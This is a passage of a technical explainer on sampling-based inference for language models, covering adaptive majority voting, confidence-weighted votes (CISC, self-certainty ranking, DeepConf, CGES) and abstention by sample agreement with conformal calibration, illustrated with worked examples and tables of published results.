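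An operator can save samples by stopping early when the first answers mostly agree. Bahuguna's rule was to draw eight samples and return the leading answer if at least 75% of them gave it, and otherwise to vote over 64. For Qwen, this used an average of 40 samples per question and was 36.8% accurate, compared with 36.9% for always using 64.

In *PETS*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) define the *self-consistency rate* as the probability that a vote over a limited number of samples returns the same answer as a vote over infinitely many. They then distribute a fixed total number of samples across questions to maximise the average rate.

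Questions differ greatly in how many samples they need. With two possible answers, if the model gives one of them 90% of the time, a single sample has a 90% chance of matching the answer that would win with unlimited samples. If the model gives it only 60% of the time, reaching the same match rate takes a vote over about 41 samples. Extra samples don't always help most on the questions that need the most, because a near tie can stay unclear even after many samples. Going from one vote to three raises the match rate by 7 percentage points when the favoured answer has a probability of 90%, 10 points at 80%, 5 points at 60% and only 0.5 points at 51%.

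*PETS* has two versions. The first is for cases where all the questions are available from the start. It estimates how the answers to each question are distributed, draws the next sample for the question where it could improve the rate most, and then updates the estimate. The second version handles questions that arrive one at a time, and it starts by drawing four samples for each. A question is probably easy if all four answers match and hard if they all differ. The software then sets the number of samples based on earlier questions whose answers split in a similar way.

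Liu and colleagues tested both versions with five reasoning models, using a majority vote over 64 samples to approximate a vote over infinitely many. With all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions available at once, *PETS* matched the 64-sample vote on every question using 2,780 samples from Qwen3-4B, or about 14 per question. Giving every question the same number of samples required 11,013. When questions arrived one at a time, *PETS* saved 30% to 55% of samples on GPQA, depending on the model. The savings were less reliable on small sets of competition problems, where *PETS* increased the number of samples one model needed from 415 to 504.

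The savings look smaller when measured by accuracy. At the budget of 2,780 samples, equal allocation already matched the vote of 64 on 96% of questions, and its accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 69.7% for *PETS*. Across the five models, the difference in accuracy on GPQA ranged from 0.2 percentage points in favour of equal allocation to 1.0 in favour of *PETS*. Perfect agreement with a larger vote may not be worth the extra samples if the last few disagreements hardly affect how many answers are right.

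The self-consistency rate also doesn't measure whether the answer is true. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, a higher rate means the vote is more likely to return it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more sampling helps little in such cases. Better allocation reduces the compute the vote needs, but it can't correct an error that most of the samples share.

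## Weighting votes by confidence

Plain majority voting gives every sampled answer one vote, even when the model is far more confident in some answers than in others. Confidence-weighted voting gives sample i a weight wᵢ and returns

the answer a that maximises Σ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

If all the weights are equal, this is the plain vote.

The weights can come from several confidence signals. The software can ask the model to rate each answer after giving it, either from 0 to 100 or as 0 or 1. With the 0 or 1 rating, the software can also use the probability that the model assigns to the token "1", known as *P(True)*. Other signals need no extra question, such as the average probability of the tokens in the response, or *self-certainty*, which measures how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens over all the others. A signal can also cover only part of the reasoning, such as its least confident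 stretch.

### Adding confidences or adding log-odds

How the confidences are combined can decide the result. Suppose one sample answers A with a confidence of 0.9, and two samples answer B with a confidence of 0.6 each. If the software adds the confidences, B wins by 1.2 to 0.9. The *log-odds* of a confidence c are log(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.20 for 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. If the software adds the log-odds instead, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81.

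Log-odds are the best possible weights if there are only two possible answers, the votes are independent and the confidences are calibrated. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of A are 1 to 1. A vote for A with confidence c multiplies these odds by c/(1 − c), and a vote for B with confidence c divides them by the same factor. Adding and subtracting log-odds is equivalent to multiplying and dividing by these factors. In the example, the odds become 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so A has an 80% probability of being right. A vote with a confidence below 0.5 gets a negative weight because it is evidence for the other answer.

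If there are K possible answers and wrong votes are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, the best weight is log[c(K − 1)/(1 − c)]. The factor K − 1 gives agreement more weight, because two wrong votes rarely match when there are many wrong answers. In the example, A still wins with four possible answers, ties with B at five and loses at six. But wrong answers from a language model often match, so this formula can give agreement too much weight.

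### CISC

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested a method they call CISC (confidence-informed self-consistency). It converts the confidence scores c into weights with a formula like the one that turns token scores into probabilities:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(cⱼ/T)

This T is a setting of the vote, separate from the sampling temperature. At a very high T, the weights are nearly equal. As T approaches zero, the most confident response outweighs all the others together. In the example with A and B, B wins if T is above about 0.43 and A wins if it is lower.

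The adjustable T was important because confidence scores for the same question tend to be very similar, and a low T magnifies the small differences between them. Wang and colleagues had already tried weighting votes by response probability in 2022, and another group had tried asking the model to check its own reasoning, but neither had much success. Taubenfeld and colleagues attribute these failures to scores that were too close together to affect the vote.

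The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, ranging from 2 to 123 billion parameters. They used about 17,000 questions from four datasets, which were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each model gave 30 responses per question, and the researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets from these to simulate votes of different sizes. They tuned T for each model and signal on a tenth of the questions.

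The table shows averages over all models and datasets. The third column gives within-question discrimination. To measure it, Taubenfeld and colleagues paired every right response with every wrong response to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. A random signal would score 50%. The last column gives the number of samples plain voting needed to match a weighted vote of ten.

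| Signal | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Relative accuracy gain, 10 samples | Samples needed by plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

With P(True), a weighted vote of ten responses was as accurate as a plain vote of about 19, so it needed 46% fewer responses. For a weighted vote of five, the reduction was 41%. Asking about confidence adds little computation, since it takes about 20 tokens of prompt and one generated token, while a response typically takes hundreds. The relative gains in accuracy were much smaller. A relative gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 60% to 60.7%.

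A bad choice of T can make weighting harmful. With confidence stated from 0 to 100 and T = 1, a response with 95% confidence has about 150 times the weight of one with 90%. This setting lowered accuracy by 1.4% with ten samples and by 2.6% with 30. Returning only the most confident response was worse, lowering accuracy by 4.5% compared with a plain vote of ten, even when confidence was measured with P(True).

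Using confidence only to break ties gave a relative gain of 0.7%, compared with 1.1% for full weighting. Much of CISC's benefit therefore comes from breaking ties, and some of the rest probably comes from near ties.

### Why calibration did not make a signal useful

The best-calibrated signal in the table, a stated confidence of 0 or 1, was the least useful for weighting votes. This is because good calibration can come entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' example, a model reports a confidence of 0.95 on easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and 0.05 on hard ones, which it gets right 5% of the time. This signal is perfectly calibrated and, if half the questions are easy, has an AUROC of 0.95, but it can never change the result of a vote because all answers to the same question get the same weight.

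A badly calibrated confidence signal can still work well for weighting votes. If every right answer had a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01, adding the confidences would give each right answer twice the weight of a wrong one. Taubenfeld and colleagues consider a model that gives the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time. They calculate that a plain vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but that fewer than ten are enough if right answers count double.

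In this experiment, calibration was a poor guide to how useful a confidence signal was for voting, but it was not a disadvantage. P(True), the most useful signal, had the second-lowest calibration error. Within-question discrimination, meaning how well a signal separates good from bad answers to the same question, ranked the four signals in order of usefulness, though this would happen by chance about once in 24 times. Calibration training of the kind used in RLCR may therefore not make a model's confidence more useful for voting unless it also improves this discrimination.

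Even P(True) had only modest discrimination, ranging from 53.5% for Qwen2.5 72B on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K, with no clear improvement in larger models. P(True) scores did seem to reflect the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students, who could not see the scores, looked for flaws in 90 responses. They found flaws in 67% of the relatively low-confidence responses and 33% of the relatively high-confidence ones. Low scores were especially common when a model had picked an option that didn't match its own result or had skipped a necessary calculation.

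### Self-certainty and ranked votes

Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, a conference paper from 2025, take the weights from the probabilities that the model computes while writing. At each position in the response, they measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens are from being equal. With n positions and V tokens in the vocabulary,

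self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ Σ log(V · p)

where the sums run over positions and tokens, and p is the probability of a token at a position. The value is zero if every token is always equally likely, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

Adding these scores would hardly change the vote. In one example, a shop sells glasses for $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price, and the question is how much 16 glasses cost. The right answer is $64. The model gave six responses:

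| Answer | Self-certainty | Ranked vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 17.13 | 6 |
| 64 | 16.94 | 5 |
| 64 | 16.36 | 4 |
| 50 | 16.21 | 3 |
| 50 | 16.13 | 2 |
| 50 | 15.87 | 1 |

The plain vote returns 50, and the most confident response says 12.5. Adding the scores also returns 50, by 48.2 to 33.3 for the right answer, because the scores are so similar that the result depends on the number of votes. Kang and colleagues instead rank the N responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank r

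(N − r + 1)^p votes

With p = 1, as in the table, 64 wins with nine votes, while 12.5 and 50 have six each. With p = 0, every response has one vote, and with a very large p, the top-ranked response's answer wins. In this example, 12.5 already wins at p = 3.

The gains were small. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a plain vote was right on 58.6% of questions with eight samples and 63.4% with 64. Ranked voting reached at most 59.1% and 64.1%. The best value of p was 0.5 with eight samples and 1.2 with 64, so p would have to be tuned for each use. Choosing the single most self-certain response gave 56.7% with 64 samples. Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty gave only 32.9%, down from 46.9% with eight samples. More samples bring more rare answers, and a single unusually confident response can give a rare answer a high average.

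Self-certainty is more helpful for writing programs, because two samples almost never match exactly and a plain vote is therefore no better than picking a response at random. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the program with the highest self-certainty among 64 samples from Llama 3.1 8B was correct 21.9% of the time, compared with 18.1% for a random sample.

### DeepConf

In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues present DeepConf, which discards low-confidence responses before the vote or stops generating them partway through. They designed it for reasoning models, whose responses, called *traces*, can run to thousands of tokens.

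Its basic measure is similar to self-certainty but uses only the most probable tokens at each position. According to *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), the confidence at a position is the negative average of these tokens' log-probabilities. It is high when one token dominates. For example, if the top four tokens have probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the confidence is 3.5, but if each has 25%, it is 1.4.

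Averaging confidence over the whole trace could hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong, so DeepConf also averages over groups of tokens, 2,048 at a time in the original work. It can then score a trace by its least confident group, by the average of its least confident 10% of groups, or by its final section.

The offline version waits until all the traces are complete. It keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of them and holds a confidence-weighted vote among these. The online version saves tokens in four steps:

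1. Complete a small set of traces for the question.
2. Use the top 10% or 90% of these to set a confidence threshold.
3. Generate more traces, and stop each one as soon as the confidence of its current group falls below the threshold.
4. Hold a weighted vote among the completed traces, and stop sampling once one answer has a large enough share or the budget runs out.

The method saves computation by cutting traces short and by needing fewer of them, but it may also stop traces that would have recovered from a doubtful passage. Keeping only the most confident 10% of traces saves more computation but makes the vote depend much more on the confidence signal.

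The method is designed for large votes. *Deep Think with Confidence* draws its samples from a pool of 4,096 complete traces per problem, and compares confidence measures with a plain vote over 512. The strict filter would leave about 51 of those 512 traces. In a vote of eight, it would leave one, which amounts to picking the most confident response.

### Stopping when one answer is probable enough

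*CGES* (2025) uses confidence to decide when to stop sampling. After each response, it applies Bayes' rule to update the probability that each candidate answer is right, and stops when any answer's probability reaches a threshold γ.

Suppose there are two possible answers, γ is 95%, and every sample gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.8. Each sample multiplies the odds of that answer by 4, so its probability is 80% after one sample, 94% after two and 98.5% after three, when the method stops. With four possible answers and errors spread evenly among the other three, the probability reaches 98% after only two samples.

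*CGES* proves that if the confidences are calibrated and its other assumptions hold, the answer it returns is wrong with probability at most 1 − γ. No other rule with the same information could guarantee that risk with fewer samples. The theory also implies that the method will find the right answer if it keeps sampling.

The assumptions exclude repeated mistakes, which are common in language models. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and these answers are right on 80% of questions. A confidence of 0.8 is then perfectly calibrated. After three samples, *CGES* would put the probability that the answer is right at 98.5%, but the true probability would still be 80%, because the second and third samples added no information. A developer would need to check the stopping rule's actual error rate on questions with known answers before relying on γ.

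### A test of 280 combinations

Althoubi tested seven weighting methods in the same experiment that measured how often wrong answers coincide. Six used one signal each: a probe, token entropy, log-probability, response length, agreement, or the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six with a formula fitted on MATH-500. With eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 combinations, each with eight samples per question.

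No combination was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave equivalent results in 98.5% of cases, and in the remaining 1.5% the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain from weighting was about 0.6 percentage points on the 90 AIME problems and 0.15 points on the 500 MATH-500 problems.

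The lack of significant results is weaker evidence than it sounds. Correcting for 280 tests makes the strictest p-value threshold about 0.0002. To reach it, a weighted vote would have to win at least 13 disagreements with the plain vote and lose none. The average combination had fewer than four disagreements, so most could not have reached significance however good the weights were. Althoubi also calls the tests conservative and gives more importance to the rate of agreement.

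One of the seven methods also had to agree with the plain vote, because it based the weights on agreement among the samples, which either favours the most frequent answer or is the same for every answer to a question. This doesn't explain why the weighted vote almost never changed the outcome with the other six methods.

The number of samples may be part of the reason. If six of eight samples agree, the other two can win only if their weights are on average more than three times as large. Many of the questions also left little room for improvement, since plain voting was already right on 88–97% of MATH-500. The models had no more than 32 billion parameters, although Taubenfeld and colleagues' results give no reason to expect better signals from larger ones. Althoubi did not test filtering, so the results do not apply directly to DeepConf.

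The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Taubenfeld and colleagues' relative gain of 1.1% is at most about one percentage point of accuracy. They could detect it because they tested nine models on about 17,000 questions. Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500 questions, so a gain of that size would change about five answers.

Althoubi also found that in the fitted formula for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the final answer's tokens counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A weighting rule tuned on an ordinary model can therefore fail on a reasoning model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the signal counted against the answer in both modes. Like stated confidence, this signal may reflect commitment to an answer more than correctness.

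### Results with larger votes

*Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) compared several voting rules on the same sets of 32 responses. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the published results, for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all with reasoning on. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
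|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 77.0 | 66.4 | 44.8 | 55.3 | 38.7 |
| Most self-certain response | 75.3 | 64.9 | 45.0 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Votes weighted by DeepConf's confidence | 77.2 | 66.9 | 45.0 | 55.4 | 43.4 |
| Same, after dropping the lowest 10% | 77.3 | 69.1 | 46.2 | 55.4 | 43.4 |
| Ranked votes, self-certainty | 79.3 | 68.8 | 47.9 | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| Pairwise rule, self-certainty | 80.7 | 68.7 | 48.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

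Simple weighting made almost no difference in mathematics or on GPQA-Diamond, which agrees with Althoubi's result even with four times as many samples. The plain vote was wrong on almost half the GPQA questions, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain this. Ranked votes did better, beating the plain vote in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset outside programming. Ranking makes the weights differ substantially even when the scores are almost the same. However, the competition sets have only about 30 problems each, so a gain of 2 or 3 points is less than one extra problem solved.

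Weighting added almost 5 points on LiveCodeBench, but picking the most self-certain program did at least as well. The weights probably helped because few programs matched, so the plain vote had few matches to count.

The last row is Hua and colleagues' own method. It compares the confidence of every response that supports one answer with that of every response that supports a rival. The result is a number between −1 and 1, which shows how consistently the first group is more confident. The method averages this number over all the rivals, giving more importance to those with more votes. It then computes

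score = votes × exp(average advantage)

In the example with the 16 glasses, 12.5 has one vote and an advantage of 1, so it scores 2.7. The right answer, 64, has two votes. It loses to 12.5 but beats 50, the most frequent answer. Its average advantage is 0.5, and its score is 2 × 1.65 = 3.3. The answer 50 loses to both of the others and scores 1.1.

This method had the highest average in four of the five columns, but its inventors ran the comparison, and nobody else appears to have repeated it yet. The inventors also report that when a plain vote failed in mathematics although at least one sample was right, the responses with the right answer tended to be more confident in 70–92% of cases. Confidence therefore carries useful information about those failures, but this result doesn't measure how often weighting by confidence would overturn a correct majority.

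### A better signal

Hua and colleagues' experiments with older mathematics models separate the effect of the signal from that of the voting rule. They used 64 samples per question on MATH and 128 on two other sets. The weights came either from the model's token probabilities or from a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the steps of mathematical solutions. The table shows average accuracy over the three sets.

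| | Plain vote | Weighted by token probability | Weighted by separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 29.4% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-RL-7B | 33.1% | 33.2% | 39.8% |

The judge raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while token probabilities added at most 0.3 points. Weighted voting can therefore raise accuracy considerably when the signal distinguishes well between right and wrong answers to the same question. A model's confidence in its own work is usually a much weaker signal.

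A separate judge must read every response, and it may not work outside the subject it was trained on. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, using a judge to pick the best of 64 responses gave 95.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.0% for a plain vote. But when the task was to predict the output of short programs, the same judge reached only 48.6%, compared with 50.4% for the plain vote.

### Better accuracy or fewer samples

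The 46% saving in samples and the 1.1% relative gain in accuracy are two measures of the same result. The accuracy of a plain vote rises very slowly after the first few samples, so matching even a small improvement takes many extra votes. On GSM8K, for example, CISC saved 53% of the samples, its largest saving on any dataset, but raised accuracy by only 0.6%. On MATH, where extra samples still helped more, it saved 34% and raised accuracy by 2.0%.

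For an operator who already uses large votes, weighting by the model's own confidence is mainly a way to use fewer samples. The savings may be smaller in practice than CISC reports, because they are measured against a plain vote that always uses the same number of samples. A plain vote can also stop early when the first answers agree, which would avoid some of the same samples.

Hua and colleagues combined their pairwise rule with early stopping and raised accuracy with fewer samples. With InternLM2-Math-Plus-1.8B, a small mathematics model, the combination used an average of 31.5 samples per MATH question instead of 64, and accuracy rose from 36.5% to 39.3%. On a set of AIME problems it used 38 samples instead of 128, but accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%. The model rarely solves those problems, and weighting cannot select a correct answer that is not among the samples.

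Weighting is most likely to improve accuracy when votes are close, when right answers are outnumbered but have noticeably higher confidence scores, or when responses seldom match, as in programming. An operator can check for the second condition by measuring within-question discrimination on questions with known answers, and can use the same questions to tune the weighting. Kang and colleagues found that a few hundred questions were usually enough to choose the value of p for ranked votes.

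## Abstaining when sampled answers disagree

A majority vote returns an answer even if the winner has only two votes out of ten. The software can instead treat such disagreement as a reason to abstain:

1. Sample several answers to the question at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Measure how much the groups disagree.
4. Show an answer if the disagreement is below a cut-off, and abstain otherwise.

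This requires no training, and it works even if the operator can see only the model's text.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Software can easily group numbers, but grouping sentences requires a test of meaning. In the test Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, two answers belong together only if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. If the question is where a composer was born, "Lyon" and "He was born in Lyon" form one group. "France" is left out because it doesn't imply "Lyon", even though "Lyon" implies "France".

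The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples in the largest group. Kuhn and colleagues used *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. If p(g) is the share of samples in group g, it can be estimated as

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Suppose six of ten sampled answers are Lyon, two are Marseille, one is Dijon and one is Paris. Agreement is 60%. With natural logarithms, Lyon contributes 0.31 to the entropy, Marseille 0.32, and Dijon and Paris 0.23 each, for a total of 1.09. The table compares this result with other possible ones.

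| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.09 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

The two measures can lead to different decisions. A system with a cut-off of 50% agreement would show Lyon in both of the 60% cases, while one with an entropy cut-off of 1 would show it only when the other four samples all gave the same answer. Lyon's lead is smaller in that case, at six votes to four, so low entropy doesn't always mean a clear winner.

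Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, raise the related objection that entropy describes the whole set of samples, not the answer the user would see. If the software shows the model's response at a temperature of zero, and that response happens to be Marseille, the entropy is still 1.09. Counting the samples that match the response avoids this problem, because only two match Marseille.

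Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. An answer that the model has a 60% probability of giving has about a 17% chance of appearing in at least eight of the ten samples, and so passing an 80% cut-off.

### Counting samples that say "I don't know"

Some samples may be abstentions. Suppose four of ten samples are "I don't know", three are "Lyon", and the other three are "Marseille", "Dijon" and "Paris". The result depends on how the software counts the four abstentions.

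| Treatment of "I don't know" | Agreement | Result with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| As one more answer | 40%, for "I don't know" | Abstain |
| Left out | 50%, for Lyon | Show Lyon |
| As disagreement with every answer | 30%, for Lyon | Abstain |

Leaving abstentions out discards evidence that the model may not know the answer. Treating them as one more answer can make entropy low even when most samples abstain. If eight samples say "I don't know" and two say Lyon, the entropy is only 0.50 nats, and software that shows the most common definite answer whenever entropy is low would show Lyon. Counting abstentions as disagreement avoids both problems. One of the prompts that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use for counting matches says that generic answers don't count, which probably stops one "I don't know" from counting as a match for another.

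### Two samples and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested a minimal version of this method on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, then read both answers and judged whether they were consistent. The software returned the first answer if they were and "I don't know" otherwise.

Abstaining when two samples disagree can remove many errors if the model's wrong answers vary. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. Two independent samples are both right 36% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 4% of the time, so selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) falls from 40% to 10%. If the model instead gives a single wrong answer 40% of the time, two samples agree on it 16% of the time, and selective risk falls only to 31%.

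The table shows results for the four models without and with the check. The published scores give the shares of wrong answers and abstentions to within about a percentage point, and the last two columns follow from them.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% | −13 → 34 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% | −83 → 0 |
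| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% | −92 → −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% | −53 → −26 |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. That is worthwhile for all four models if the error penalty is above about 0.5. But at a penalty of 3, only Gemini 3 Pro clearly scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

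Kalai and colleagues also repeated the test with the scoring rule in the prompt. The table gives the score per 100 questions at a penalty of 1.

| | Question only | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The combination scored highest for every model. The check also helped at stated penalties of 3 and 9. When the stated penalty was zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by 1 or 2 percentage points. Without a scoring rule in the prompt, the check lowered accuracy for every model. Kalai and colleagues give this as an example of how ordinary tests discourage developers from reducing hallucinations.

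The method takes a little more than twice as much compute as a single answer. Because two samples either agree or don't, an operator has no cut-off to adjust to the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Choosing the cut-off with a guarantee

With more samples, the operator has to choose how much agreement to require. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that sets this cut-off using held-out questions with known answers. The method keeps the expected share of all questions answered wrongly below a target α, counting abstentions as not wrong.

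The operator first records, for each of n calibration questions, how many extra samples match the model's answer and whether the answer is right. If w is the number of wrong answers that the software would show at a given cut-off, the rule picks the lowest cut-off for which

(w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 calibration questions and a target of 5%, w + 1 can be at most 25.05, so the rule allows at most 24 wrong answers, one fewer than 5% of 500. The rule adds 1 to w, as if the model were certain to get the next question wrong, to allow for the limited number of calibration questions.

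Suppose the results on those 500 questions, with ten extra samples each, are as follows:

| Matches required | Answered | Wrong | (w + 1)/501 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 150 | 30.1% | 30% |
| 6 | 380 | 62 | 12.6% | 16% |
| 8 | 340 | 41 | 8.4% | 12% |
| 9 | 300 | 24 | 4.99% | 8% |
| 10 | 240 | 12 | 2.6% | 5% |

The rule requires nine matches. With that cut-off, the model answers 60% of the questions and gets 8% of those answers wrong, so a user who sees only the answers faces an error rate of 8%, not the 5% in the guarantee. The rule would still have accepted the cut-off if the model had answered only 100 questions and got 24 wrong, a selective risk of 24%.

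The target also differs from an error penalty. Requiring eight matches instead of nine would add 23 correct answers and 17 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty is below about 1.4. Requiring ten would remove 48 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty is above 4. Nine is therefore the best of the three cut-offs only for penalties between about 1.4 and 4. An operator who knows the penalty can use the same calibration questions to find the cut-off with the highest score.

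The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new questions. A calibration set can by chance produce a cut-off that is too low. The error rate can also be far above 5% in one subject if it is lower in others. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter rules whose guarantee should hold for, say, 95% of calibration sets. One of these rules would allow only 9 wrong answers in the example instead of 24.

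New questions must also resemble the calibration questions. Formally, the old and new questions must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A cut-off set on trivia comes with no guarantee for medical questions, and a new version of the model needs recalibration.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with an early Gemini Pro model, which gave one answer at a temperature of zero and ten more at 0.9. They compared two abstention rules, one based on matches between answers and the other on the probability of the response. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, many answers were long. With 3,200 calibration questions and a 5% target, the model gave 3.5% wrong answers and abstained on 33% of questions under the match rule, compared with 3.8% and 61% under the probability rule. On TriviaQA, where answers are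 short, the two rules performed similarly overall.

The basic rule kept the average error rate below the target in almost every test. The evidence for the stricter rules is weaker, because one of them averaged about 11% wrong answers on Temporal Sequences with 300 calibration questions and a 10% target. That result should be very unlikely if the rule works as described.

The rule abstains on every question if the calibration set is too small. With a 5% target, the minimum is 19 questions, because 1/(n + 1) is above 5% for any smaller n. This happened in the experiments with 10 and 15 questions, where the rule abstained on everything.

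The guarantee also depends on accurate grading. On Temporal Sequences, a language model graded each response against the reference answer, and in a check of 100 responses it accepted 4 that were wrong. By the same formula, the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes setting the thresholds for matching and abstaining together, on a single calibration set.

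On TriviaQA, with 800 calibration questions and a 10% target, the rule that used a simple count of matches abstained on every question, because even requiring ten matches out of ten left too many errors. On at least 80 of the 800 questions, the model's answer was wrong and all ten extra samples appeared to match it. A finer score, based on the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible number of matches, could still separate some of these cases, and it met the target by abstaining on 65% of questions.

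### Errors that every sample repeats

No cut-off on agreement can remove a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a *self-consistent error*. In their experiments, they counted an error as self-consistent if the response at temperature 0 was wrong and all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 had the same meaning as that response.

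In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The tests used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. As models improve, self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of confidence signal separate right answers from each type of error. The probe here is a small neural network. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models and both datasets. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

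| | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Response probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The figures for semantic entropy were also 0.46 and 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ alone. Its failure follows almost directly from its definition, because the entropy is zero when all the samples agree, and no right answer can have a lower value. The results for the other signals are more informative because their definitions don't imply failure. A model that repeats an error also tends to assign it a high probability and to endorse it when asked, although its internal activations still contain some evidence that the answer is wrong.

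### How much a cut-off helps on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined agreement in three models from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. The data contain 265,000 samples, 50 for each run of a question from GPQA-Diamond or AIME. The table shows what an 80% agreement cut-off would have done on GPQA-Diamond. The first column is the error rate of majority voting without abstention.

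| | Wrong, no cut-off | Coverage with cut-off | Selective risk with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For gpt-4.1, the largest of the three models, 48% of high-agreement answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). The cut-off withheld almost a quarter of its answers but lowered its error rate by only about 4 percentage points. On the same questions, the cut-off lowered gpt-4.1-mini's error rate by 12 points. The larger model's sampled answers agreed more often but were no more accurate, so high agreement was a weaker sign that an answer was correct.

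The 48% figure calls for caution because the samples come from 53 participants in a university course, who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding reran 48 of the questions with known versions and 20 samples each. Both models got 48% right, but gpt-4.1 again had higher average agreement (89% compared with 82%). The rerun was too small to confirm that gpt-4.1's agreement was a worse guide to correctness. The models are from 2025, and none had the reasoning training of current leading models.

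Some of the agreement may have come from the multiple-choice format. According to Althoubi, the accuracy of the majority answer in one of Ding's tests fell from 50% to 29% when the answer options were reordered, which suggests that the model chose partly by position. Shuffling the options between samples would make that preference show up as disagreement. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, agreement predicted correctness better for all three models.

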